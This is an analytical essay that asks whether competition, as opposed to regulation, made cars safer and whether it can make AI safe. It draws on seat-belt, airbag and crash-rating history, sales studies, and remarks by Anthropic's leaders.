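# Whether competition made cars and aircraft safer, and whether it can do the same for AI

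## The argument that competition will make AI safe

Some leaders of AI companies believe that competition will make artificial intelligence safer. They argue that customers prefer safe products, so a company that makes its AI safer will take business from its competitors, which will then have to make theirs safer too. Cars are a common comparison, because carmakers advertise good crash-test results and buyers can look them up. Some of the most open advocates of this view work at Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models and one of a handful of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models.

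Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, made this argument at an event that WIRED magazine hosted in December 2025. She said that nobody asks for a less safe product. She also compared Anthropic's practice of publishing its models' weaknesses, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do something its maker trained it to refuse), to a carmaker publishing its crash tests. A crash test shows a company wrecking its own product, so publishing it helps sales only if buyers take it as a sign that the company looked for faults and fixed them, and if they think less of a rival that publishes nothing. Publishing jailbreaks would help Anthropic's sales only if its customers reacted in the same way.

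She gave a fuller version in spring 2026 at Stanford's business school, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published as a transcript. Asked how Anthropic manages the tension between safety and revenue, she said the two conflict less than people expect. Most of Anthropic's revenue, she explained, comes from businesses, which dislike risk and don't want Claude to invent facts. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she said, a line that also appears in The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). Two years earlier, in Stanford eCorner's *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI [Entire Talk]* (2024), she reported that customers' most common request about model quality was for fewer hallucinations (statements that the model makes up), and that reliability mattered a lot to insurers, healthcare companies and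 legal firms.

These remarks use the word "safety" for several different things. Amodei's list at Stanford ran from chemical and biological weapons to child safety and election misinformation, while her examples of what customers ask for are mostly about reliability. A law firm tired of invented citations has an obvious reason to pay for a fix, but it is less clear that the firm would pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. The argument has to cover preventing such misuse as well as improving reliability.

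Jack Clark, another co-founder, made the commercial argument more bluntly in *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME. He said Anthropic's essential bet is that "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". The company hopes for what it calls a race to the top, in which each firm copies or exceeds the others' safety practices. For example, Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. In the notes titled *Anthropic leadership conversation*, Clark gives another example, saying that rival labs almost immediately "cloned" Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

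Customers play no visible part in either example. Firms may copy a safety practice because recruits, reporters or lawmakers expect it, so a race to the top could happen even if competition for buyers contributed little. But the claim about buyers does have outside support. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools, which help get a model to do what people intend. Anthropic has also sold well to large companies, and Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, links this to its reputation for safety.

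### Who sets and who rates safety in cars and aviation

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal standards that set the legal minimum for every new car. Carmakers certify their own compliance, and NHTSA tests samples and can order recalls. NHTSA also runs the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which crashes cars in a laboratory and awards them up to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, publishes separate crash ratings. A car can meet every federal standard and still rate poorly. Ratings have no legal force, so they change cars only if buyers care about them or carmakers think buyers do.

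Aviation relies much more on government approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before the aircraft may carry passengers, and it must certify the airline as well. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes the causes, but it can only recommend changes. The FAA doesn't give airlines star ratings for safety, and airlines rarely mention safety in their advertising. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites research by the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines already avoided advertisements showing mountains, night flying or maintenance work, in case they reminded people of crashes. Gioino warns Anthropic that talking about safety frightens the general public, even if it reassures engineers and corporate buyers.

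For AI, the closest thing to a crash-test report is the system card, a document written by the company that sells the model. It covers the model's abilities, test results and known faults.

### Market discipline and the other ways to make firms careful

Market discipline is pressure on a firm to behave well because customers, investors or insurers will penalize it for behaving badly. Suppose a carmaker sells a model whose brakes sometimes fail. Buyers hear about it and go elsewhere, investors sell their shares, and the company redesigns the brakes to stop the losses, without being ordered to. Competition on safety goes further, with firms winning customers by being safer than their rivals, or by seeming to be.

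Under regulation, an agency would set a standard for the same brakes and forbid the sale of cars that miss it, whether or not buyers care. Under liability law, an injured driver can sue, and a court makes the carmaker pay if the driver can show that the brakes were at fault. A country can have both. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies stay liable for harm even when they have followed new safety rules.

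Insurance falls between market discipline and law. An insurer that expects to pay for a car's brake failures will charge more to cover the car or its maker, so the risk of a rare accident becomes a regular expense. This counts as market discipline because a private party makes the firm pay, but much of what insurers pay out is liability that courts and legislatures created.

Firms can also cooperate on safety. If all carmakers agree on a common brake test, none of them gains by skimping on it. Such agreements take safety out of the competition, though antitrust law limits what rivals may agree on. In AI, they appeal to people who fear a race to the bottom. Lawfare quotes a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI and warned that even if one lab wants to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up", which pushes everyone to speed up.

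Two common problems can stop market discipline from working. One is information asymmetry, which means that the seller knows more about the product's quality than the buyer does. Someone selling a used car knows that the gearbox slips, but the buyer finds out a month later. Suppose half the used cars of some model are sound and worth $10,000, and the rest are bad and worth $6,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer about $8,000. At that price many owners of sound cars keep them, so the share of bad cars on sale rises and buyers lower their offers again. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970. In the case of safety, a company can't charge for an improvement that buyers can't detect, and a rival that skips the improvement saves money and loses no sales. Published tests are one remedy, which is why Daniela Amodei's argument depends so heavily on the crash-test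 comparison.

The other problem is an externality, a harm to people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. A cheap wood stove heats the buyer's house but sends smoke to the family next door. Better information doesn't help, because the buyer may know about the smoke and still prefer the cheap stove. In the interview with Perrigo, Dario Amodei said that being a public benefit corporation, whose board may weigh a public mission against investors' returns, lets Anthropic do right by people "outside the market transaction who didn't consent to that transaction". His answer relies on how the company governs itself rather than on customers paying to protect strangers.

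### The premises

Amodei and Clark made their case in talks and interviews, and neither set it out step by step. For it to hold, something like the following must be true.

1. Buyers want safety and will pay for it. It isn't enough that they approve of safety; they must give up some money, speed or convenience to get it.
2. Buyers can see which product is safer, and can see it before they choose.
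3. Failures are frequent and uniform enough to compare. A fair comparison needs enough failures of the same kind, and a measure of exposure (miles, flights, conversations) to divide them by.
4. Buyers, firms and society survive the failures they learn from.
5. The harm falls on the buyer, so that the person who chooses the product has a reason to avoid the harm.
6. The reward for safety exceeds the reward for speed or low price.

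If all six hold, a firm that neglects safety loses money, and rivalry pushes the whole industry towards safer products.

The fourth premise is that the harm from each failure will be limited. Companies in a competitive market learn by trial and error. When a car's brakes fail, the people inside may be hurt, customers leave, and the company redesigns the brakes. This is tolerable as long as each failure harms few people compared with the number who benefit from the lesson, and the company survives to apply it.

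Some of the premises also have substitutes. A testing laboratory can judge a product for buyers who can't judge it themselves, and a court can make the manufacturer pay when a product harms strangers. But each substitute relies on something other than customers choosing between products, and some need a government.

Anthropic's leaders have been most candid about the sixth premise. In the summer of 2022 the company finished training its first Claude model and held it back for more safety testing. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Perrigo judges that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Dario Amodei compared the choice to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. If two labs both test for three more months, neither loses customers to the other.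 If only one tests, the other takes its customers. So both release now, and both sell a less tested product than they would have liked. Premise 6 amounts to the claim that customers care enough about safety to change these payoffs, so that the lab that waits gains more than it loses.

In 2026 Daniela Amodei told the Stanford audience that safety and business had been fully aligned "until pretty recently", and that the tension now is about time. Anthropic had just withheld a new class of model over fears of cyberattacks, and customers wanted it anyway. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the filing Anthropic made before selling shares to the public to mean that the company won't slow the pace of frontier development on its own, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to improve its own AI. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*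 describes a model of racing AI firms, by the economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, that reaches the conclusion in the headline.

The argument needs stronger premises to support a stronger conclusion. Few people deny the weak conclusion, that competition brings some safety improvements. *Don’t rely on a race to the top*, an essay critical of Anthropic's strategy, accepts it outright, noting that customers get upset when a model is unreliable and that the company hurries to fix it, even on a Sunday. The disagreement is over the strong conclusion, that competition brings enough safety, including against the worst outcomes.

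### The case that regulation did the work

The opposing view is that markets have already failed to make products safe. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, an essay whose title echoes Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, argues forcefully that markets reward qualities people can evaluate, while the hazards that kill people are often ones they can't. A car buyer can't learn from a test drive how likely the suspension design is to make the car roll over. Pregnant women who took thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, could not have known what it would do to a fetus. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept the drug off the American market by refusing to approve it until the manufacturer supplied better data. A customer can't demand such data, and the children who were harmed had not chosen the drug.

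The essay also describes a pattern in how industries respond to proposed safety rules. They first deny the harm, then say the evidence is too uncertain to act on, and then say customers will demand safety if they want it. Once the rule is in force, they find it costs less than they predicted and start to advertise the resulting safety.

This last step does the most damage to the market argument because it explains away the best evidence for it. A carmaker that boasts about its crash rating today is competing to exceed a legal minimum, often on tests that a government agency designed, for buyers who grew up expecting seat belts and airbags. On this view, an industry starts competing on safety after it has lost the fight over regulation, and an industry that has never had that fight, such as AI, shouldn't expect the same results. The essay therefore puts the burden on anyone who says the market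 will make AI safe to explain why this time is different.

Critics have said similar things about AI companies' promises. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI policy research body, told Perrigo that the safety commitments of Anthropic and its rivals "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive", and that governments need to back them with rules.

Anthropic's leaders don't claim that the market can do everything. Daniela Amodei said at Stanford that sensible regulation will also be needed, and Turan (2026) reported in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* that her brother wants mandatory testing modelled on the FAA's. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* proposes combining baseline standards with a market that rewards companies for exceeding them. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* proposes positive incentives to steer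 market forces towards safety. Its example is Volvo, which built its brand on safety while its rivals competed on horsepower and design. The open question is how much competition adds to safety, with or without regulation.

The history of cars can help show whether buyers or rules drove the improvement in safety. If buyers drove it, safety equipment should have spread widely before any law required it. If rules drove it, the equipment should have stayed rare, or an optional extra that few people paid for, until the law required it. Dates alone can mislead, because a carmaker that expects a rule may fit the equipment early and seem to be responding to customers.

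## Seat belts and airbags before and after they were required

American carmakers used to say that safety doesn't sell. If they were right, the first premise of the market argument fails for cars, because buyers wouldn't pay for protection even when it was offered. Early sales of seat belts and airbags were poor, but buyers may not have cared about safety, they may not have known what the devices did, or carmakers may not have offered them at a reasonable price through dealers who were willing to sell them. Only indifference would count against the premise, because better advertising or a keener competitor could fix the other two problems.

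### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

Nash Motors, a small American carmaker, installed seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and reported a year later that owners had used only 1,000 of them. George Romney, an industry executive, later told Congress that customers had wanted the belts taken out. In *Seat Belts*, a history written for NHTSA, Ronan (1979) counters that until 1955 nobody had paid for a serious effort to explain what belts were for.

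Accident data that Cornell University published in 1954 showed that ejection from a car more than doubled the risk of significant injury, but many people thought they would be safer if a crash threw them clear. Others feared that a seat belt would trap them in a fire or under water, which happened in well under 1% of accidents that injured someone. Buyers also had no way to tell a good belt from a bad one. When the testing organisation Consumers Union bought 39 brands in 1956, two-thirds failed its tests, including belts that Chevrolet, Pontiac, Studebaker and Packard sold as options. The carmakers' trade association, which General Motors (GM) dominated, had already told the American Standards Association that work on a belt standard would be premature.

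In September 1955 Ford began promoting the safety of its 1956 models. Robert McNamara, a Ford vice-president, had backed the company's crash research. The new cars had stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to collapse slowly on impact. Lap belts and a padded dashboard were optional. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to almost $22 million, and set aside a third of it to advertise safety. In late January 1956, with Chevrolet pulling ahead, Ford's top management ordered a return to styling and performance. By late summer Ford had dropped safety from its advertisements.

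The industry took this as proof of its saying. The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, still records that selling safety did not bring more car sales. Ronan rejects the idea that the campaign reduced sales. Ford's factory sales fell 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell 26.6%, and Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* also finds little evidence that the campaign drove customers away.

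Ronan goes further and argues that safety did sell. Some officials in McNamara's division believed the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than the company expected. They could be right, since Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had hardly changed its own, but nobody can say how Ford would have done without the campaign.

The options are better evidence, because buyers had to pay extra for them. About 11% of 1956 Fords were ordered with belts, or one in seven by Ford's own count, and 45% with the padding. Ford pointed out that only 4% of buyers had chosen power steering in its first year, but power steering cost much more than belts, so the comparison makes belts look more popular than they were. McNamara told Congress that demand for belts had far exceeded expectations, and that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month. The figure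 for belts may therefore understate how many people wanted them. Ronan estimates that 5% to 7% of buyers across the industry chose belts.

The padding cost $16, while belts added only $9 to the price of the package (although Ronan elsewhere puts an installed pair at about $30). At those list prices, four times as many people bought the more expensive device. Padding required nothing of the driver, and nobody was afraid of being trapped by it. Nearly half of Ford's customers were therefore willing to pay something for protection, and much of the resistance to belts seems to have been specific to belts.

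GM, meanwhile, tried to discourage seat belts. Its engineering vice-president, Charles Chayne, said that a belt's sudden pressure could cause serious damage. The trade association's belt committee, chaired by a GM engineer, concluded in 1955 that it would be unethical for its engineers to recommend belts. It relied partly on a study in which researchers dropped dogs strapped into window-washers' belts. Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the report, and the association never published it. Ronan also repeats Ralph Nader's account that GM executives pressed their former colleagues at Ford to end the campaign, because talk of collisions would hurt everyone's sales.

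Yet GM also began to offer belts in late 1955, after Ford had advertised them. For about six months, the market worked as its defenders describe.

### Belts become compulsory, but few people wear them

In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. It joined a lap strap and a diagonal chest strap at a single buckle, so a driver could fasten it with one hand and it held the upper body as well as the hips. Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent for free, but American companies went on selling lap belts, and shoulder belts became normal in American cars only after a federal standard required them.

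State governments acted before the federal government. Wisconsin passed a law in 1961 requiring front belts in new cars, and other states followed with laws on belts or the anchorages to attach them. By the 1964 models, American carmakers were fitting front lap belts as standard. Almost every new car therefore had belts years before the federal requirement took effect in 1968. This doesn't show that customers wanted them, because a company that sells the same car in fifty states has good reason to build it to the strictest state's rules. The last clear measure of what customers would choose for themselves is the 5% to 7% figure from 1956.

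Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. The book accused the industry of knowingly building dangerous cars, and its best-known chapter attacked the handling of GM's Chevrolet Corvair. GM hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee in March 1966. That September President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for all new cars. McNamara had warned his colleagues at Ford a decade earlier that the government would step in if the industry did not act voluntarily. Ronan thinks it conceivable that Ford's retreat helped bring about the law.

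After the 1968 requirement, new cars came with seat belts at no separate charge, but most people didn't fasten them. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported in *Passive Restraint Systems* (1982) that average drivers buckled up only 10% to 15% of the time, and NHTSA put belt use at 12.5% in 1984. This is the strongest evidence of indifference in this history, since the belt was already in the car and took only a couple of seconds to fasten. Ignorance may still have played a part. *Auto Safety Regulation* (Arnould and Grabowski, 1981) examined poor information as one possible reason why so few people used such an effective device.

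Belt use also depended on how much effort it took. Volkswagen sold its Rabbit with either ordinary belts or automatic ones, which wrapped around the occupant when the door closed. About 34% of owners with ordinary belts wore them, while 78% of those with automatic belts left them connected. Part of the gap is due to an interlock in the automatic-belt Rabbits, a device that stops a car from starting if the belt is undone. The government had required interlocks on all new cars in the 1974 model year, but drivers disconnected the wires, and Congress scrapped the requirement within months.

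Laws that required people to wear seat belts changed their habits. New York was the first state to require it, at the end of 1984, and most others followed. By 2012, belt use had reached 86% (Kahane 2015, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*).

### General Motors sells 10,000 airbags

Because so few people wore belts, regulators wanted passive restraints, which protect occupants without their having to do anything. The airbag was the obvious candidate. The federal government first proposed requiring airbags in 1969, with a deadline of January 1972, then spent two decades postponing, rewriting, repealing and restoring the rule.

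GM was at first the carmaker most willing to install airbags. In 1970 it told the government that it would have them on all its cars by 1975. In 1973 it cut its planned production of cars with airbags from 1 million to 150,000. It built about 10,000, all large models, between the 1974 and 1976 model years, and then stopped, saying customers didn't want airbags.

*Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) gives reasons to doubt that explanation. The airbag's price was reasonable at $235 to $315, which GM said was well below its own cost. But a 1976 *Wall Street Journal* survey found that many dealers knew little about the airbag, rarely mentioned it and often talked interested customers out of it. Some people who wanted an airbag car couldn't find one. GM answered that it had given dealers a ten-minute film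 and placed a full-page newspaper advertisement in the 20 biggest markets. According to *Passive Restraint Systems*, though, GM officials acknowledged that the company's failure to promote the airbag partly caused the weak demand.

GM also had a reason not to try very hard to sell airbags, because good sales would have strengthened the case for a mandate, and a court had recently overturned the government's airbag rule. Dealers were not the only obstacle to sales. *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983), a Booz, Allen and Hamilton study based on interviews with dealers and consumers, concluded that anyone who wanted to sell airbags would first have to calm people's fears and doubts about them.

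Experience with airbags seems to have reduced opposition to them among the few owners who had them. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) reports surveys of GM owners from 1976 and 1977. In these, 32% of people with small cars and 20% of people with large cars said they wouldn't have an airbag in their next car even if it were free, compared with only 4% of owners whose large cars already had airbags. Most of that last group had presumably wanted an airbag before they got one, so the gap overstates the effect of experience. Still, it is hard to explain refusing a free airbag except by fear or misunderstanding.

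A much better test of what buyers wanted was planned in January 1977, when the Transportation Secretary, William Coleman, persuaded Ford to build 140,000 airbag cars and GM to build 300,000. Bags for the driver and front passenger were to cost about $100 together, and three insurers promised discounts. Five months later Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, ordered passive restraints in all new cars by the 1984 model year. The manufacturers then dropped the programme, as their agreements allowed, so regulation prevented the test.

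The Reagan administration repealed Adams's rule in 1981, before any car had to comply. Insurers, who pay for injuries, sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour in the State Farm case. It held that the repeal was arbitrary because the agency had not properly considered simply requiring airbags. The Court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against airbags.

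### The 1984 rule and Chrysler's change of mind

The rule that followed in July 1984 let carmakers choose the device. Each company had to put passive restraints in 10% of its cars for the 1987 model year, 25% for 1988, 40% for 1989 and all of them from 1990. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt-wearing laws in time, which didn't happen. Automatic belts satisfied the rule, and NHTSA estimated that they would add $40 to the price of a car, against $220 for a driver's airbag and $320 for driver and passenger airbags. To offset some of the price difference, the rule gave carmakers extra credit for airbags during the phase-in, and a later change let them keep an ordinary belt on the passenger side of cars with a driver's airbag until September 1993.

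Abeles and colleagues give the number of cars sold with each device, from which one can work out the shares.

| Model year | Driver's airbag | Passenger airbag | Automatic belts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1% | 0% | 15% |
| 1988 | 2% | 0% | 29% |
| 1989 | 6% | 0% | 40% |
| 1990 | 25% | under 1% | 65% |
| 1991 | 37% | 1% | 62% |
| 1992 | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| 1993 | 59% | 15% | 29% |
| 1994 | 81% | 56% | 11% |
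| 1995 | 93% | 83% | 0% |
| 1997 | 99% | 99% | 0% |

For the first three years the industry did slightly more than the rule required, almost entirely with the cheap device. Mercedes-Benz had offered airbags since 1984. Ford sold over 5,000 airbag-equipped Tempos to the federal government and then offered the airbag to the public for $815, but the *Wall Street Journal* again reported that Ford and its dealers resisted buyers who asked for it.

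Chrysler then dropped its opposition to airbags, which its chairman, Lee Iacocca, had fought for years. As president of Ford, Iacocca had argued against them to President Nixon in the Oval Office, a meeting Nader recalls in *Airbags and Nixon*. Stars and Stripes (1988) reported that Chrysler's announcement in May 1988 came as a surprise. By the 1990 model year, the company had made driver's airbags standard on all its American-built cars, about a million vehicles, including the cheapest. The Los Angeles Times' *Chrysler to Hike Price of '90 Models 5%* (1989) reported that the airbag added an average of $450 to the price, which Chrysler said was less than it cost the company.

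Chrysler advertised the airbag harder than anyone had before. In one television commercial, Iacocca sat across from a woman from Maryland who had driven head-on into a tree and walked away. In another, a stuntman threw the crash-test dummy out of the car, took its seat and drove into a barrier at 21 miles per hour. Chrysler also made a commercial about a head-on collision in Virginia between two of its LeBarons, which both drivers survived with minor injuries.

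Competitors also moved toward airbags. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that GM had planned airbags for fewer than 15% of its 1990 cars and automatic belts for the rest. In July 1991 GM moved its date for putting driver's airbags in every car a year earlier, to the fall of 1994. Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1991) attributed the change to customer demand and Chrysler's success. Japanese companies had airbags in only 6% of the 1990 cars they sold in America, compared with a third for Detroit's carmakers, but two years later they were slightly ahead, by 54% to 49.5%.

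This is real competition on safety, since no law required a driver's airbag in 1990 or 1992 and companies chose a device that cost several times as much as the legal alternative. But they had to install one or the other. *Selling safety automotive ads find new focus* (Judge, 1990) observed that carmakers were partly trying to look good while complying with rules that obliged them to add safety features whether or not buyers wanted them. The share of cars with a driver's airbag quadrupled in the year the rule first covered every car. Chrysler would not have saved the full $450 per car by leaving out the airbag, because it would have had to pay for automatic belts instead, which many drivers hated.

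There was no such race to install passenger airbags while an exemption still allowed an ordinary belt on that side. In 1993, only 15% of new cars had a passenger airbag. The exemption ended that September, and the share for 1994 rose to 56%.

Congress ended the argument in December 1991 with a clause in a large transportation bill that required driver and front-passenger airbags in 95% of each company's cars for the 1997 model year and in all of them from 1998, with light trucks a year behind. When the law passed, about 37% of that year's new cars had a driver's airbag and 1% had one for the passenger. The law confirmed an already strong trend toward driver's airbags. It also made passenger airbags permanent when customers had barely begun to buy them, although the 1984 rule was about to force carmakers to install them anyway.

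### What buyers would pay

Mannering and Winston (1995) make the most direct economic defence of the market in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*. They concluded that carmakers offered airbags because consumers were willing to pay for them, and that consumers became willing to pay more as they heard about other people's experiences with airbags from the media and friends. They estimated that the average buyer would pay $331 for a driver's airbag in 1991, $393 in 1992, $505 in 1993 and $512 in 1994 (figures reproduced by Abeles and colleagues).

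These numbers support the explanation that early demand was weak because buyers knew little about airbags. Buyers could have learned much more about airbags in three years, but their basic wish to survive a crash can't have grown by half in that time. The numbers also show how far Chrysler was ahead of demand. If the estimates are right, the average buyer in 1991 valued an airbag at over $100 less than Chrysler had charged two years earlier, and valuations passed that price only in 1993. A carmaker that waited for average demand to cover the cost would not have installed airbags before then.

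It is less clear that the estimates show a market working without help from the rule. Millions of people had seen an airbag work, or knew someone who had, because the 1984 rule had pushed carmakers to install them. The usual alternative to an airbag was also an automatic belt. Abeles and colleagues suggest that some buyers chose airbags less because they wanted them than because they disliked automatic belts, in which case part of the $331 was what buyers paid to avoid a nuisance the government had created. Every industry figure they interviewed said that regulation came first and consumer demand second. Those people had an interest in saying so, because they had spent years claiming that nobody wanted airbags, but they also knew first-hand what had happened.

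Opinion polls are a poor substitute for this kind of evidence, because almost everyone approves of safety when no price is mentioned. NHTSA's 1984 analysis lists 12 surveys on whether the government should require passive restraints, and only two of them mentioned a cost. In one of those two, from 1983, 51% of respondents supported requiring airbags at $100, 35% at $320 and 19% at $500. Daniela Amodei has observed that nobody asks for a less safe product, which would have been true of all these respondents, including the 81% who did not support the requirement at $500. An industry official told Abeles and colleagues that 85% of consumers value safety features highly and 15% will pay for them.

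Car buyers came to care more about safety. In surveys from the 1980s, fewer than 10% named it as the most important quality in a car, and by the late 1990s about a third did. Different pollsters ran the earlier and later surveys, so the size of the change is uncertain. The increase fits what people in the industry told Judge in 1990, that baby boomers cared more about safety now that they were parents. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a decade of airbag commercials taught people to ask about safety.

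Antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, suggest roughly how widely demand alone could spread a safety device at the time, because no federal rule then required them on cars. GM made a cheap version and fitted it to 80% to 90% of its cars from 1994 to 2001. Detroit's average levelled off below 70%, and Japanese companies fitted antilock brakes to about half the cars they sold in America, though experts had predicted that nearly all cars would have them by the end of the 1990s. Crash studies in the 1990s had found smaller benefits than people hoped for, which probably hurt sales. GM then stopped making them standard on most of its 2003 models to save about $160 per vehicle, a saving it could not legally have made on front airbags.

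## Crash ratings and how carmakers responded

In the summer of 1980, a Ford vice-president told Jack Gillis, a 30-year-old official at NHTSA, that safety doesn't sell. Executives at the other car companies had told him the same. Gillis then ran his own focus groups. According to *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless*, a 2021 Motherboard article, he learned that people did ignore safety in the showroom, but mainly because they wrongly believed that the government kept unsafe cars off the market and that all cars were equally safe. If Gillis was right, publishing a comparison should change what people buy, and carmakers should then change what they build.

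### From the barrier to the grade

NHTSA already crashed cars to check that they met the federal standards, which at the time meant protecting a dummy in a head-on crash at 30 miles per hour. Joan Claybrook, who ran the agency under President Carter, couldn't require more without a new rule. But she could run the crash at 35 miles per hour, when a car carries about a third more energy, and tell the public what happened to the dummy. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) dates the resulting program, the US NCAP, to 1978. Gillis put the results into the *Car Book*, and most of the cars in it failed. Hundreds of thousands of people asked for a copy. The Reagan administration dropped the book, so Gillis left the agency and published it himself. NCAP adopted its five-star scale later.

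IIHS began its own ratings in 1995, and Euro NCAP, the European scheme, followed in 1997. NHTSA's frontal test uses the full width of the car, but in IIHS's original test only 40% of the car's front hits the barrier, at 40 miles per hour. The barrier crushes somewhat as another car would, so the test imitates an off-centre head-on crash between two similar cars, in which part of the front structure has to absorb most of the energy. Sensors in a belted dummy record the forces on its head, neck, chest and legs. Engineers also measure intrusion, which is how far the wreckage pushes into the space where people sit.

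Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, explain how IIHS turns these measurements into a grade, using its side test as the example. Each measurement is graded good, acceptable, marginal or poor according to fixed cut-offs. Each body region, such as the torso, gets the worst grade among its measurements. The car's structure gets a separate grade, based on where the pillar behind the driver's door ends up relative to the driver's seat. IIHS combines these grades into one for the test by adding up demerits. Cars with high enough grades across the tests earn a Top Safety Pick or Top Safety Pick+ badge. NHTSA bases its stars on the estimated chance of serious injury. Until 2011, its frontal test counted only injuries to the head or chest.

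The badge omits much of what the sensors record. Liu and colleagues describe two nearly identical cars, one with 12.4 centimetres of intrusion and the other with 12.5, that fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. Frontal ratings also leave out weight, because hitting a fixed barrier is like hitting a car of the same size. This is how the Kia Rio could win the badge for 2018 and 2019 and still have the highest driver death rate in IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines*.

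### What a good rating does to sales

It is hard to measure how much a safety rating increases sales, because cars that do well in crash tests may also be better built or come from more trusted brands, and so might sell well without any award. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, address this problem by using year-to-year changes in the requirements for the IIHS award, which can cause a car to lose its award without getting any worse. For the 2017 model year, a car could win Top Safety Pick with any headlights. For 2018, its headlights had to be at least acceptable, and for 2019 it also had to do acceptably in a new passenger-side crash test.

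Duong and Scott used registrations of new cars in Texas cities from 2014 to 2019 to compare models that had the same grades on each of eight tests but differed in whether they had the award. They found that the award raised demand for a model by about 11%. An award would take the average model's market share from 0.6% to roughly 0.66%. A model that sells 100,000 cars a year would sell another 11,000.

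The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error about half its size, so the true effect could be close to zero or as high as 25%. Two checks support it, though. Requirements from earlier years had no significant effect on current sales, as one would expect if people respond to the award itself. Carmakers also publish their list prices before IIHS announces the awards, so differences in list price are unlikely to explain the result. Duong and Scott found an effect of about the same size in a similar comparison using NHTSA's five-star rating, but the data were much poorer.

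Some of the 11% comes from advertising, because carmakers and dealers promote the cars that win. A company that can profit from advertising a safety award still has a reason to win it, even if few buyers would have looked it up.

IIHS has published much larger numbers. In August 2012 it released the first results of a new, harder frontal test, and the Volvo S60 was one of two cars out of 11 to get a good grade. The results reached an estimated 204 million viewers, counting repeats. On the same day, Volvo issued a press release, *Volvo S60 Earns Top Rating of "Good" in IIHS' New Crash Test* (2012), which listed the rivals it had beaten. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) reports on a telephone survey of 206 dealerships. Among the 158 that gave sales figures, S60 sales rose 41%, from 267 in the week before the announcement to 376 in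 the week after.

That comparison depends heavily on the week chosen as the baseline. The 156 dealerships with figures for all four weeks sold 317, 261, 329 and 369 S60s. The second week, just before the announcement, was poor for every Volvo. From the first week to the fourth, S60 sales rose only 16%, while Volvo's total sales fell by about 10%. But the first week isn't a fair baseline either, because it included the end of July, when dealers often push to meet monthly targets. The S60's share of Volvo's sales is a steadier measure. It was 30% and 33% in the two weeks before the announcement, and 40% and 39% in the two weeks from the announcement on. So the rating probably sold S60s, but some of the buyers may have come in for a different Volvo, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

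A second survey had a comparison group. In May 2013 the Subaru Forester did well in the same test, and the Jeep Patriot got the lowest grade. Cicchino (2013) reported in *Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Vehicle Sales* that Forester sales rose 14% from the week before to the week after. But sales of Subaru's other models rose 9% over the same period, and the later week ran into the Memorial Day weekend, when many dealers run promotions. In *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013), IIHS's president summed up the two surveys as "Safety sells." Duong and Scott's figure is more trustworthy than either survey because it covers years of sales across the whole market and compares cars that performed alike in the tests, and because IIHS has an interest in showing that its ratings work.

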